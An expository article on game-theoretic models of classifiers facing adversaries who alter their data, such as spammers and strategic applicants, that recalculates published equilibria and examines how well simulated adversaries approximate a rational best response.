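# Testing simulated adversaries in classification games against the rational-adversary assumption

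## The game between a classifier and an adversary who changes the data

A binary classifier is a rule that sorts items into two classes, such as email into spam and legitimate mail, or loan applications into good and bad risks. The rule usually comes from machine learning, in which a program takes past items labelled with their true class (the training data) and picks the rule that sorts them with the least error. A spam filter can err by blocking a legitimate message (a false positive) or by letting a spam message through (a false negative). These errors are rarely equally harmful, since losing a job offer matters more than seeing one more advert.

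A classifier's accuracy on past items is a guide to its accuracy on future ones only if both come from the same source, and they no longer do once somebody reacts to the classifier. Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010) observed in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries* that in spam filtering and intrusion detection, the training data and the later data no longer come from one population, because adversaries transform what they send. *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) gives the example of credit card fraudsters, who adjust how much they charge per transaction and per day, and at what kinds of business, to avoid setting off an alert.

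Game theory is a common way to model this. The learner chooses the classifier, and the adversary chooses a transformation, which is a change to its data and so to the distribution of items the classifier receives. The word "adversary" carries no moral judgement, and a student polishing a college application counts as one. Each player is assumed to maximise a number called its payoff. The adversary's payoff is usually the gain from passing the classifier minus the cost of the change. A best response is the action with the highest payoff against a given action of the other player. A rational adversary always picks the transformation with the highest payoff, given what it knows.

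Programmers design most simulated adversaries in this literature to be rational. Researchers can test whether the code produces a rational adversary, and whether actual spammers or applicants resemble one.

### A filter with a threshold at 10

Suppose a filter gives every item a score and blocks those above 10. The adversary gains 1 for each item that passes and nothing for a blocked item, and loses 0.2 for each unit by which it changes a score. Four items start with scores of 8, 12, 14 and 16.

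| Starting score | Cost of reaching 10 | Payoff from moving to 10 | Payoff from staying | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | already passes | none to gain | 1 | stay |
| 12 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | move to 10 |
| 14 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | move to 10 |
| 16 | 1.2 | −0.2 | 0 | stay |

The items that move go to exactly 10. Moving an item from 12 to 9 would also get it through, but at a cost of 0.6 instead of 0.4. Moving it to 11 would cost 0.2 and not get it through. The break-even point is 15, where the cost of moving to 10 equals the gain.

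Suppose thousands of items have scores spread evenly from 0 to 20. After a rational shift, the items that began between 10 and 15 all sit at 10, leaving a spike there and a gap where they used to be. Items below 10 stay put because they already pass, and items above 15 stay put because moving to 10 would cost more than passing is worth. The signs of a rational adversary in data are therefore bunching at the boundary, no movement by items that already pass, and no change that costs more than it gains. The rule that produces these patterns is still standard. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (2026) has agents respond only if the change turns a rejection into an acceptance and costs less than the acceptance is worth.

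The marks are specific to this model, though, because they depend on the adversary knowing where the threshold is and on the threshold staying there until the changed item arrives.

### Who moves first

A learner who sees the spike at 10 will want to do something about it. Lowering the threshold to 9.9 catches both of the items that moved, at the price of a few legitimate ones between 9.9 and 10. So the threshold of 10 and the shift to 10 do not form a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone. Write $u_L$ and $u_A$ for the two payoffs, $f$ for the classifier and $a$ for the transformation. The pair $(f^*, a^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium if

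$$u_L(f^*, a^*) \ge u_L(f, a^*) \ \text{for every } f, \qquad u_A(f^*, a^*) \ge u_A(f^*, a) \ \text{for every } a.$$

In the example, the adversary responds to the new threshold by moving to 9.9, the learner lowers the threshold again, and this process may never end. Once the threshold is below 7, the adversary stops moving the items at 12 and 14 because the cost of moving them exceeds 1. A learner that gives enough weight to false positives then does better by raising the threshold, and the cycle restarts.

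In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, moves first and cannot take the move back. The follower sees the move and plays a best response, which the leader anticipated when choosing. If the learner leads, it picks the $f$ that maximises $u_L(f, a(f))$, where $a(f)$ is the adversary's best response to $f$. In the example, it might publish a threshold of 5. Passing would then cost more than 1 for everyone who started above 10, so they stay where they are and the filter blocks them. Those between 5 and 10 move down to 5 and pass. This restores the learner's old dividing line at 10, without the two players repeatedly adjusting to each other. It works only if the legitimate items between 5 and 10 move as well. If honest senders never change those messages, the filter blocks them.

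*On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) uses a simple game with two actions per player to show how much the order of moves can matter. The row player's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players move at once, the row player does better with Up whatever the column player does. The column player anticipates this and plays Left, so each gets 1. If the row player can commit to Down beforehand, the column player plays Right and the row player gets 2. By committing to choose between the rows at random, the row player can get an expected payoff approaching 2.5.

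In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, the order of play makes no difference if players may randomise. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the Nash and Stackelberg strategies then coincide. But most classifiers are fixed rules, and committing to a fixed rule that the opponent can see may be a disadvantage. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who commits to rock loses to an opponent who sees this and plays paper.

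Zero-sum is a poor description of most of these contests. Brückner and colleagues point out that a fraudster wants profit, which is not the exact opposite of an email provider's goal of catching spam with almost no false positives. A learner that prepares for an opponent who only wants to do damage tends to be too pessimistic.

A simulation can aim at a Nash or a Stackelberg equilibrium. Brückner and colleagues hold that playing a Nash equilibrium is rational only if both players act at the same time, both know both cost functions and all available actions, both try to minimise their own cost, and exactly one equilibrium exists. If there are several, players who aim at different ones can end up with a combination that is arbitrarily bad for either. In *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, Brückner and Scheffer (2011) prefer to have the learner move first, because spammers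 can probe a filter before they write. Their version doesn't require a unique equilibrium or an adversary who is unaware of the learner's move, but it still assumes that the adversary minimises a cost. They also note that some earlier models, including that of Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues, have the adversary move first, which they find at odds with the intuition of an adversarial problem.

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) gives a reason to take that reversed order seriously, which is that the slower player is in effect the leader. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers have time to find the best response to it. If the provider retrains every couple of hours and the spammers rewrite their messages once a week, the spammers need to plan for the filter that will exist after it has reacted to their change. Both sides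 can be better off when the learner follows. In one of the paper's regression examples, agents can shift their features by a limited amount to raise their predicted outcome. With a limit of 2 and a true coefficient vector of length 1, the paper's formulas give the learner an avoidable loss of 0.4 when it leads and 0.25 when it follows. The agents gain 0.4 as followers and 0.5 as leaders. As leaders they shift by only 1, because a larger shift would make the learner give the features less weight.

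Against a classifier that learns quickly, a rational adversary may have no reason to bunch data at the current threshold, so the absence of a spike there does not by itself show that the adversary is irrational.

### The two founding models

In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues named the field and introduced its first formal game. Earlier methods for drifting data let the data change over time, but not as a function of the classifier. Dalvi and colleagues defined a Nash equilibrium for the problem but did not use it, because computing one is generally intractable when the number of possible actions is doubly exponential in the number of features. They also called the assumption of optimal play by the opponent, on which equilibrium strategies rely, "highly unrealistic in our case".

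What they did instead was give each player one move. The learner first trains a naive Bayes filter, which adds up the evidence from each word as if the words were independent, and it does so as though nobody tampers with email. The adversary takes this filter to be final. For each blocked spam message $x$ it finds the cheapest altered version that passes, $\mathrm{MCC}(x)$ (for "minimum cost camouflage"), and applies

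$$A(x) = \begin{cases} \mathrm{MCC}(x) & \text{if the filter blocks } x \text{ and the change costs less than } \Delta U_A \\ x & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $\Delta U_A$ is the gain from getting a blocked message through. This is the threshold example with words in place of units. The learner then works out what spam looks like after such changes and builds a second, adapted filter. The adversary never gets to answer that one, so nothing guarantees that the result is an equilibrium of either kind.

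They tested it on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. In the simplest version, the spammer could only add words. Each added word lowered the spammer's payoff by 1, and each delivered spam message raised it by 20. With a false positive counted as ten times worse than a missed spam message, the plain filter missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it, while the adapted filter missed 93 under attack. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, the attack was weaker, and the plain filter missed 408 messages. The repair was also less complete, as the adapted filter still missed 164.

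The adapted filter also blocked no legitimate mail in the word-adding version, where the plain one had blocked two messages. The reason shows how much weight the rationality assumption carries. A rational spammer would never send a blockable message unaltered if a cheap disguise exists, so the adapted filter reasons that a message which looks like undisguised spam of that sort must be legitimate. That helps the odd honest sender whose mail reads like an advert. It follows from the same formula that a lazy spammer, who sends last year's message without changing a word, gets through. The experiment contained no lazy spammers. Dalvi and colleagues did write that real adversaries will often act suboptimally, and left the matter to future work. (They also let the two players carry on for more rounds, and in the word-adding game the learner's utility alternated between two values without settling.)

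In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) recast the problem for people who want a good decision, such as applicants to a school. Their opening example is the number of books in the parents' home, which correlates strongly with success at school. Once an admissions office uses that number, parents can raise it by filling the attic with unread books. In the game, a player called Jury publishes a classifier $f$. A second player, Contestant, sees $f$ and may change an input $x$ to $\Delta(x)$ at a cost $c$. Jury's payoff is the probability that the decision on the changed input matches the true class of the original. Contestant's payoff is the average of $f(\Delta(x)) - c(x, \Delta(x))$, where $f$ is 1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection, so going from rejection to acceptance adds 2. A rational Contestant leaves accepted inputs alone and moves a rejected input to the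 accepted point with the lowest cost if that cost is less than 2. If the cost is exactly 2, Contestant leaves the input unchanged.

This is a Stackelberg game in which the learner goes first and every input can move, including those of deserving applicants. In the 2004 game, only malicious inputs could move. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient method that comes close to the best achievable accuracy for a broad class of cost functions, in which the cost of a move is how much more the new position costs than the old one. The method is essentially the one used in the example with the threshold of 5, where the learner works out how far people will move and shifts the threshold by that much. For cost functions in general, even approximating the best classifier closely is NP-hard, meaning no efficient method exists unless P = NP.

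They considered zero-sum models a bad fit because a good student's admission to a good college pleases both sides, and they counted the 2004 game among those models. But that game was not quite zero-sum. The spammer gained 20 from a message when the learner lost 1, and the spammer's loss from adding words was not a gain for the learner.

Their own experiment used 7,076 short reviews from the Brazilian site Apontador, half of them labelled spam. They trained the classifier on one cost function and let the simulated spammers respond under a different one. The classifier still beat a standard support vector machine, a common type of classifier, even when the spammers could change their data only a little. The experiment is a fair test of a classifier that assumes the wrong costs, but each simulated spammer still computed an exact best response.

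### Three questions about a simulated adversary

A figure like 93 missed messages out of 481 can mislead for quite different reasons, and it helps to keep them apart.

Two checks help establish whether a simulation has solved its own game. Programs often look for an equilibrium by letting the players adjust in turn, but this search can stop early, cycle, or end at a point that depends on where it began. A convergence check repeats or restarts the play to see whether it settles, and whether it settles on the same point each time. A deviation check tests whether either player could gain by leaving the reported equilibrium. For example, "threshold 10, spike at 10" would fail this check if reported as a Nash equilibrium, because the learner gains by lowering the threshold to 9.9.

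The simulated attack may not be the best one available. Suppose the program in the threshold example tries only steps of three units. It moves the item at 12 down to 9 at a cost of 0.6, when moving it to 10 would cost only 0.4. For the item at 14, one step is too short and two steps cost too much, at 1.2, so the program leaves it blocked, although moving it to 10 would have been worthwhile. The filter then looks safer than it is. A deviation check on the adversary's side means searching harder for a better attack, or using a game simple enough to compute the best one exactly.

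**Do real adversaries act rationally?** Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Rational Illusion* that people don't, because they feel costs more than gains, judge outcomes against a personal reference point and give small chances too much weight. A learner who expects rational moves can then err in two ways. It may defend against changes that never come. For example, with the threshold at 5, an honest applicant at 8 would gain 0.4 by moving but may not bother, and would then fail where the old threshold would have passed them. People may also change more than the model predicts, in ways the classifier doesn't defend against. The argument relies heavily on general findings from behavioural economics, so it is a good reason for doubt but doesn't measure how far any particular group of spammers or applicants departs from the formula. Measuring that requires a behaviour check, which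 compares recorded or observed changes with the ones a rational adversary would have made.

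## Synthetic benchmarks in which the rational attack can be computed

With synthetic data, the researcher chooses the distributions of the two classes, the transformations open to the adversary and both players' payoffs. If there are few enough transformations, a program can try them all and find the best one, which can then be used to check a faster solver's answer. Researchers can't find the best attack from a collection of real spam, because the senders disguised the messages before anyone collected them and outsiders rarely know what the senders spent on each disguise.

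Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, study settings such as lending, in which changing an applicant's features may also change whether the applicant repays. To score a classifier, they need to know whether someone who raised their income from one level to another would then have repaid the loan. Real records can't show whether the same person would have repaid at each income, so the paper's main experiments use fully synthetic data.

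### One feature and one multiplier

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues worked through the fullest set of examples. Their adversary, who leads, picks one transformation $T$ for the whole bad class, and the learner replies with its best classifier, $h_T$. The adversary's gain from $T$ is its expected payoff after that reply:

$$W(T) = \int_{L_T} g(T,x)\, f_b^T(x)\, dx, \qquad g(T,x) = \max\left(k - a\,|x - x_0|,\ 0\right).$$

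Here $f_b^T$ is the distribution of bad items after the transformation, and $L_T$ is the set of values that $h_T$ passes. An item that passes after moving from $x_0$ to $x$ earns $k$ minus $a$ for each unit of change, but never less than zero. A blocked item earns zero, with no penalty for the change, so this adversary is bolder than the one in the threshold example, who was penalized for every change.

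Since $W$ includes the learner's reply, the Stackelberg equilibrium is at the maximum of $W$. With a single feature, a program can evaluate $W$ on a fine grid of transformations and pick the one with the highest value. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues did this for all their basic one-feature simulations.

In the main set-up, good items make up 65% of the data and follow a normal distribution with mean 5 and variance 0.64, written N(5, 0.64). Bad items follow N(1, 0.36). The adversary multiplies every bad value by $T$, so $T = 1$ leaves them unchanged, while $T = 4$ raises their mean from 1 to 4 and their standard deviation from 0.6 to 2.4. The learner's Bayesian classifier knows both distributions and passes a value unless blocking it has the lower expected loss. An unchanged bad item that passes is worth $k = 1$ to the adversary.

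Before any transformation the classes barely overlap, and the learner gets about one item in 450 wrong. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues plot the equilibria and don't list them. For the case in which both kinds of error cost the same, their formulas give roughly these values:

| Penalty $a$ | Best multiplier | Adversary's gain | Learner's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| no transformation | 1 | near 0 | 0.0022 |
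| 0 | 4.0 | 0.45 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 0.02 | 0.04 |

When changes carry no penalty, the learner's error rises to more than 80 times its starting value. A penalty of $a = 0.2$ per unit of change removes most of the adversary's gain but hardly helps the learner. A typical bad item has to move from about 1 to about 5, for a total penalty of $4a$, so the adversary still gains by moving it, though less, until $a$ exceeds 0.25. At $a = 0.7$ the plotted error is close to zero. If blocking a good item counts ten times as much as passing a bad one, the learner lets more items through, and the plotted error peaks at about 0.23.

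The grid search finds the best multiplier, but a different kind of attack could do better. Suppose the adversary could add 4 to every bad value, as in Liu and Chawla's shifted Gaussians. The bad class would become N(5, 0.36), and its density, weighted by the class proportions, would lie entirely below that of the good class, so the learner would pass everything. With no penalty the adversary would gain 1 instead of 0.45, and with a penalty of 0.2 it would gain 0.2 instead of 0.13. The learner's error would be 0.35 in both cases. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues chose Gaussians because a linear transformation of a Gaussian is still a Gaussian, and the same is true when a constant is added. An exhaustive search covers only the attacks someone has listed, and here a slightly longer list would have nearly doubled the error.

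### The best feature at the start and the worst at the end

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues mainly wanted to help the learner choose which features to measure. In one example, the learner can measure only one of three features, the classes are of equal size, and both kinds of error are weighted equally. The initial errors follow directly from the distributions.

| Feature | Good class | Bad class | Penalty $a$ | Initial error | Equilibrium error |
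|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | N(1, 1) | N(3, 1) | 1 | 0.159 | 0.16 |
| X2 | N(1, 1) | N(3.5, 1) | 0.45 | 0.106 | 0.13 |
| X3 | N(1, 1) | N(4, 1) | 0 | 0.067 | 0.23 |

X3 separates the classes best at the start but is the worst choice at equilibrium, because the adversary can shrink its values without penalty. X1 has the heaviest penalty and its error barely changes, but it never separates the classes very well. X2 is the best choice at equilibrium, although both its penalty and its initial performance are middling. In *Adversarial Data Mining*, a later survey of their work, Kantarcioglu and Xi use the same table to argue against choosing features by penalty or initial performance alone.

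Under the printed distributions, the adversary's best multiplier for X3 is about 0.42, which gives the adversary a gain of 0.115 and the learner an error of 0.25, not the printed 0.23. A multiplier of 0.5 gives the printed error and almost the same gain, 0.113. The ranking of the three features doesn't change. But where the gain is this flat near its peak, a solver can come within 2% of the best gain and still be noticeably off on the learner's error.

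### Words that are either there or not

Many spam features are binary, such as whether a message contains a blacklisted address. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues model such a mark with a variable that is 1 if the message carries it and 0 if not. In their example, 80% of all mail is spam. The mark appears in 80% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail, and the learner's penalty for blocking a legitimate message is three times its penalty for passing a spam message. The adversary's transformation $T$ is the share of marked spam in which it hides the mark.

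This game is small enough to solve by hand. Spam without a visible mark makes up this share of all mail:

$$0.8 \times (0.2 + 0.8T) = 0.16 + 0.64T.$$

Legitimate mail without the mark makes up $0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$ of all mail, and at three times the cost it weighs 0.54. The learner passes unmarked mail as long as the spam in it weighs no more than the legitimate mail:

$$0.16 + 0.64T \le 0.54 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad T \le \tfrac{19}{32} \approx 0.594.$$

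For marked mail, the learner compares $0.64(1 - T)$ of spam with $3 \times 0.02 = 0.06$ of legitimate mail, so it blocks marked mail until $T$ reaches $29/32$. When $T$ is between $19/32$ and $29/32$, it therefore blocks all mail, and the adversary earns nothing.

The adversary gains by hiding more marks until $T$ reaches $19/32$. A spam message that never had the mark is worth 3 if it passes. A disguised one is worth $3^{0.5(1-T)}$, which is about 1.25 at $T = 19/32$ and still more than a blocked message is worth. The adversary therefore raises $T$ to exactly $19/32$, where 67.5% of spam gets through, up from 20%. At this point the learner is indifferent between blocking only marked mail and blocking all mail, since both give it a loss of 0.6. Above $29/32$ the learner passes only marked mail, but so little spam still carries the mark that the adversary gains at most about 0.13, compared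 with 1.19 at $19/32$.

If a blocked legitimate message costs six times as much as a missed spam message, unmarked mail is always worth passing. The legitimate part weighs 1.08, and the spam in it can never weigh more than 0.8. The only question left is when the learner gives up on marked mail too, and that happens when

$$0.64(1 - T) \le 0.12 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad T \ge \tfrac{13}{16}.$$

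At $T = 13/16$ the learner passes everything, and the adversary's gain jumps from about 1.32 to 1.59. Hiding more marks only damages messages that would have passed anyway, so the adversary stops there. In the first version the gain drops sharply just past the best attack, and in the second it jumps at the best attack, so a solver that overshoots slightly in the first or falls slightly short in the second gets the gain badly wrong.

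Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues also made disguises steadily more damaging, and found that the adversary cut back noticeably only when the penalty parameter $a$ had fallen to about −1.5 (in this version a lower $a$ means a heavier penalty). Nearly the same threshold can be derived with calculus. With a negative $a$, a disguised message is worth $3^{aT}$, and the product $T \cdot 3^{aT}$ is largest at $T = 1/(|a| \ln 3)$, which is below $19/32$ once $a$ is below about −1.53. At that threshold a disguised message is worth 0.37, an eighth of an undisguised one. Discouraging this adversary takes a very heavy penalty, much heavier than in the Gaussian example.

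The formula also provides a check on their larger simulation, which has 25 such features and examines all 2,300 sets of three. There they searched numerically for the best $T$ for each feature. For three features with $a = -4$, the exact answer is 0.23 each time, and their table lists 0.21, 0.25 and 0.29. Even at 0.29, the adversary earns only about 3% less from disguised messages than at the exact answer. Under the attacks they found, the learner's error ranged from 0.05 for the best set of three to 0.51 for the worst, although before the attack the worst sets also separated the classes well.

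### Where search misses the best attack

Grids quickly become impractical as the number of features grows. With 100 values per feature, one feature needs 100 evaluations of $W$, two need 10,000 and five need 10 billion. Each evaluation also requires a new classifier and an estimate of the integral.

For larger problems, Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues propose simulated annealing, a random search modelled on the cooling of physical systems. To evaluate a transformation, the program draws a sample of transformed bad items, computes the learner's best reply, and averages the profit over the sample, counting zero for blocked items. It then tries a random transformation close to the current one. If the new one earns more, the program moves there. If it earns less, the program may move anyway, with probability

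$$\exp\left(\frac{W_{\text{new}} - W_{\text{current}}}{\text{temperature}}\right).$$

At a high temperature the program accepts nearly any move, so it can leave a local peak. As the temperature falls, it accepts fewer moves and settles on a solution.

It is hard to judge how well this works for these games. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues write that they tested the algorithm and it "performed up to expectation", but they left out the details for lack of space. They didn't use it in their one-feature simulations, because it takes too long, and they used a different shortcut in the larger ones. Kantarcioglu and Xi describe the algorithm again in the survey but report no test results. They add that in theory it should be run several times, because equilibria that are equally good for the adversary may differ for the learner. The convergence theorem cited in the original paper covers a finite set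 of options and a suitably slow cooling schedule. A continuous transformation needs a fine grid before the theorem applies, and the theorem doesn't establish whether a run of practical length comes close to the optimum.

One of their own examples shows how a random search can miss the best attack. The good class is N(0.216, 0.3168) and the bad class N(0.36, 0.88), with equal numbers in each and no penalty. Multiplying the bad values by 0.6 exactly reproduces the good distribution, so the learner can do no better than guess. Because this classifier passes items when the evidence is tied, it passes everything, and the adversary gains 1. About 68% of bad items pass if the multiplier is slightly above 0.6, and about 32% if it is slightly below. A random search over a continuous range has practically no chance of choosing exactly 0.6, so it would find a gain of about 0.68.

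Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues defend such near misses because they still show which way the adversary will move. They also write that a near miss gives a much smaller learner's error than the true equilibrium, which can't be right for a close one. Near the equilibrium the two distributions are almost identical, so any rule gets about half the items wrong, and the error approaches 0.5 from both sides. In this example a search would get the error right and the gain wrong, the reverse of what happened with X3. The peak at 0.6 also depends on the convention that the classifier lets ties through. If it blocked them, the gain at 0.6 would be zero, and no multiplier would be best, because one closer to 0.6 would always be better.

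The shortcut they did use treats each feature as if it were the only one. For each feature, the program finds the transformation with the highest one-feature gain, and the adversary applies all of these transformations together. In three tests with two features each, they compared the result with the exact equilibrium.

| Test | Heuristic multipliers | Exact multipliers | Heuristic gain | Exact gain |
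|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent features | 3.6 and 2.3 | 3.7 and 2.1 | 0.2465 | 0.2519 |
| Correlated features | 3.6 and 2.3 | 3.3 and 2.2 | 0.2717 | 0.2877 |
| Different distributions | 4.1 and 0.3 | 7 and 0.3 | 0.0673 | 0.1124 |

In the first two tests the heuristic loses 2% and 6% of the gain. In the third it finds only 60%, because it stops at a multiplier of 4.1 on the first feature, where the exact answer is 7. It also puts the learner's error at 0.034 instead of 0.056, which makes the classifier look safer than it is. The heuristic does correctly predict that an adversary penalized for changes will stretch the first feature. Without the penalty, the worst attack for the learner mainly stretches the second.

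That third test matters because they went on to rank feature sets by the heuristic alone. Five Gaussian features give 31 possible sets, and they considered it infeasible to compute exact equilibria for all of them. The pair X4 and X5 (from a new list of features) had the second-lowest initial error of the ten pairs, 0.023, and the highest error under the heuristic attack, 0.297. A reversal that large would probably still appear under a better attack. Small differences between sets might not, since the heuristic may have come close to the best attack on one set and missed it by 40% on another.

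Grids can also be checked against formulas. In one example by Góis and colleagues, the learner chooses among straight-line rules with two parameters, and agents will spend up to a budget $\delta$ on changing their features. The formula for the learner's error has up to $9^4 = 6{,}561$ cases. They used a grid search to find the case that contains the best rule, solved that case exactly, and got the same answer as the grid. By combining the two methods, they also found that a rule using only the causal feature (the one that affects the outcome) is the best straight-line rule in this example once the budget reaches 1/3. Their general theorem had guaranteed that such a rule is best once the budget reaches 1/2.

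### An answer key for single items

In strategic classification each agent chooses its own move, so a benchmark can include the correct answer for each agent. Acceptance is worth 2, as in the game of Hardt and colleagues. If the classifier is linear and the cost of moving grows with the square of the distance, an exact formula gives the best response, which is to take the shortest route to the boundary whenever the gain from acceptance exceeds the cost of moving.

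Geary, Gao and Gouk (2026), in *Non-Linear Strategic Classification Made Practical*, used this formula to evaluate two solvers on a pair of two-dimensional Gaussian clouds. The first is a common method that follows the gradient of the agent's payoff. Because a yes-or-no decision has no useful gradient, the method replaces the decision with the classifier's continuous score. The agent then gains from raising its score even when the decision stays the same. With a linear classifier, every agent takes the same step in the same direction, however far away the boundary is. In the plots, some points move much farther than they need to in order to cross the boundary, while others that would have gained by crossing don't cross.

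Their own solver keeps the original problem, which is to find the lowest-cost point that the classifier accepts, subject to a cost below 2. It handles the two conditions with Lagrange multipliers, which act as adjustable penalties for violating them. On the Gaussian clouds, its moves match the formula.

For a neural network there is generally no such formula, so simulated moves can't be checked against the rational ones. Geary and colleagues instead rank solvers by how many of their moves succeed. They first cancel every simulated move that fails to win acceptance or costs 2 or more. Any remaining move is worth making, so a rational agent in the same place would also have been accepted. The number of successes is therefore a lower bound on the number rational agents would achieve, and of two solvers, the one with more successes is closer to that number. On a data set of bank customers, the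 gradient method got 0.4% of the points past a small neural network, and Geary and colleagues' solver got 12.8% past it.

Their solver did better on eight of the nine data sets. On the ninth, which concerns employees, the gradient method succeeded with 17.3% of the points and theirs with 15.6%. So at least 17.3% of those points could have passed, and their solver, which matched the formula exactly on a linear classifier, missed some of them on a network. We cannot tell from the ranking how many more points both methods missed.

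### Real records with simulated moves

A common compromise is semi-synthetic data, in which a program changes real records. Geary, Gao and Gouk (2025), in *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers*, call the Give Me Some Credit records a popular testbed, where the task is to predict which borrowers will soon be in financial distress. The credit simulator that researchers use to check convergence runs on the same records. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues built a lending case study from another company's loan data.

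An attack computed on real records is still simulated, and its results can depend more on the choice of solver than on anything in the data. In the 2025 experiments, one network trained without accounting for strategic behaviour was vulnerable to 27% of the borrowers when the attack was computed with the gradient method, and to 80% of them when it was computed on the same records with the Lagrangian method.

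Góis and colleagues simulate even more. They take income and age from a real credit data set, and generate both a hidden factor that influences repayment and the repayment itself. This tests whether their results hold when incomes and ages have realistic distributions, but not whether income affects repayment in the way they assume, since they wrote that rule themselves.

| Benchmark | What the researcher fixes in advance | What it therefore cannot test |
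|---|---|---|
| Shifted or stretched Gaussians | Bell-curve distributions, one kind of move, a penalty per unit of change | Whether real data have this shape, and whether an adversary would prefer another kind of move |
| Binary word features | Independent words, their frequency in each class, the damage a disguise does to profit | Whether spammers change words in combination or invent new ones, and what a disguise really costs them |
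| Semi-synthetic records | The rule by which people move, their costs, and sometimes the true outcomes | Whether the people in the records would move at all, and whether they would move that way |

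## Checking whether the simulated adversary could do better

Few classification games come with an answer key. But anyone who has the payoff formulas can run a deviation check without knowing the true equilibrium, by letting one player choose again under the same rules and measuring the gain. If a simulation reports the classifier $f^*$ and the transformation $a^*$, the adversary's gain is

$$\varepsilon_A = \max_a u_A(f^*, a) - u_A(f^*, a^*).$$

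The learner's gain, $\varepsilon_L$, is defined in the same way with the transformation held fixed. Both gains are zero at an exact Nash equilibrium. If neither gain exceeds $\varepsilon$, the pair is an $\varepsilon$-equilibrium.

This formula is wrong for the leader in a Stackelberg game, because the follower will see the leader's new move and react to it. If the adversary leads and $f(a)$ is the learner's best response to $a$, the gain to measure is

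$$\max_a u_A(f(a), a) - u_A(f(a^*), a^*).$$

The follower's own check is the ordinary one, with the leader's move held fixed.

### What a failed search proves

In zero-sum games, researchers often combine the two players' gains from switching to a best response into one number. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines exploitability as the average of these gains, which is zero at an equilibrium. The two reported payoffs cancel out, so computing exploitability requires only the two best-response payoffs.

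The hard part of this check is finding a best response. Finding a better attack proves that the reported point is not an equilibrium, but failing to find one proves much less, because the search may have missed it. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (2016) explains why for poker. The searching program plays legal poker, so on average it can't win more than the worst-case opponent would, and its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on exploitability.

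Timbers and colleagues measured how loose this bound can be. They trained a program to exploit a fixed opponent in games where they could also compute the exact figure. In two small games, Liar's Dice and Leduc poker, the program found between 86% and nearly 100% of that figure. In a simplified form of Texas hold'em, it found 98.9% against an opponent who plays at random but only 69% against one who always calls. An older method, built on a poker rule of thumb, did worse than the program against the random player (64.6%) but better against the caller (99.1%). As with Geary and colleagues' solvers, the larger figure gives the tighter bound.

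Testing against a single strong opponent isn't enough either. One of the paper's trained Leduc players lost 0.72 per game to a near-optimal opponent, but would have lost about 2.4 per game to a best response. Near-optimal play limits a player's own losses but doesn't target a particular opponent's weaknesses. Similarly, a spam filter that holds up against last year's best attack may do much worse against an attack designed to exploit it.

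### A reported equilibrium that fails the check

Liu and Chawla (2009), in *A game theoretical model for adversarial learning*, used a genetic algorithm to find Stackelberg equilibria. The algorithm keeps a population of candidate moves, favours those with higher payoffs, and makes new candidates by combining and randomly altering them. Before using monthly spam data, they tried it on a synthetic game with one feature, which is simple enough to recalculate.

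Bad items follow a normal distribution with mean 1, and good items one with mean 10. Both have a standard deviation of 2. The adversary leads by adding $s$ to every bad value. The learner then chooses a threshold $w$, blocks everything below it, and pays a penalty for moving it away from the original midpoint of 5.5. Apart from a constant factor in the learner's payoff, which doesn't affect its choices, the payoffs are

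$$u_A(s,w) = \text{FN} - \alpha\,\frac{s^2}{4}, \qquad u_L(s,w) = \frac{\text{TP} + \text{TN}}{2} - \beta\,\frac{(w-5.5)^2}{4}.$$

Here FN is the share of bad items that pass (false negatives), TP is the share of bad items that the learner blocks, and TN is the share of good items that pass. The adversary's cost is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The printed formula gives this divergence as $s^2/\sigma^2$, twice the standard value. With the standard value, large shifts would have a lower cost and the problem described below would be worse.

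For $\alpha = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.01$, the results table lists an equilibrium shift of 1.16 and a gain of 0.0175 for the adversary. Another row of the same table rules out this equilibrium. With $\alpha = 0$, the adversary shifts by 9 and 98.77% of bad items pass. The adversary could make the same shift when $\alpha = 0.01$. This would reduce its gain by $0.01 \times 81/4 = 0.2025$, to about 0.785, which is roughly 45 times the reported gain.

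The adversary still gains from this deviation after the learner replies. A shift of 9 puts the bad class exactly on top of the good one, so every threshold has the same average accuracy. Any positive $\beta$ therefore keeps the learner's threshold at 5.5, where nearly everything passes. With a shift of 8.9, the adversary still earns 0.784 after the learner's reply, so the shift doesn't have to be exactly 9.

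The following figures are recalculated from the printed formulas with $\beta = 0.01$, with the learner playing its best response to every shift.

| Shift | Bad items that pass | Adversary's payoff, $\alpha = 0.01$ | Adversary's payoff, $\alpha = 0.03$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.16 | 2.8% | 0.024 | 0.0175 |
| 2 | 4.5% | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 18.3% | 0.120 | −0.005 |
| 8 | 54.4% | 0.384 | 0.064 |
| 9 | 98.8% | 0.785 | 0.380 |

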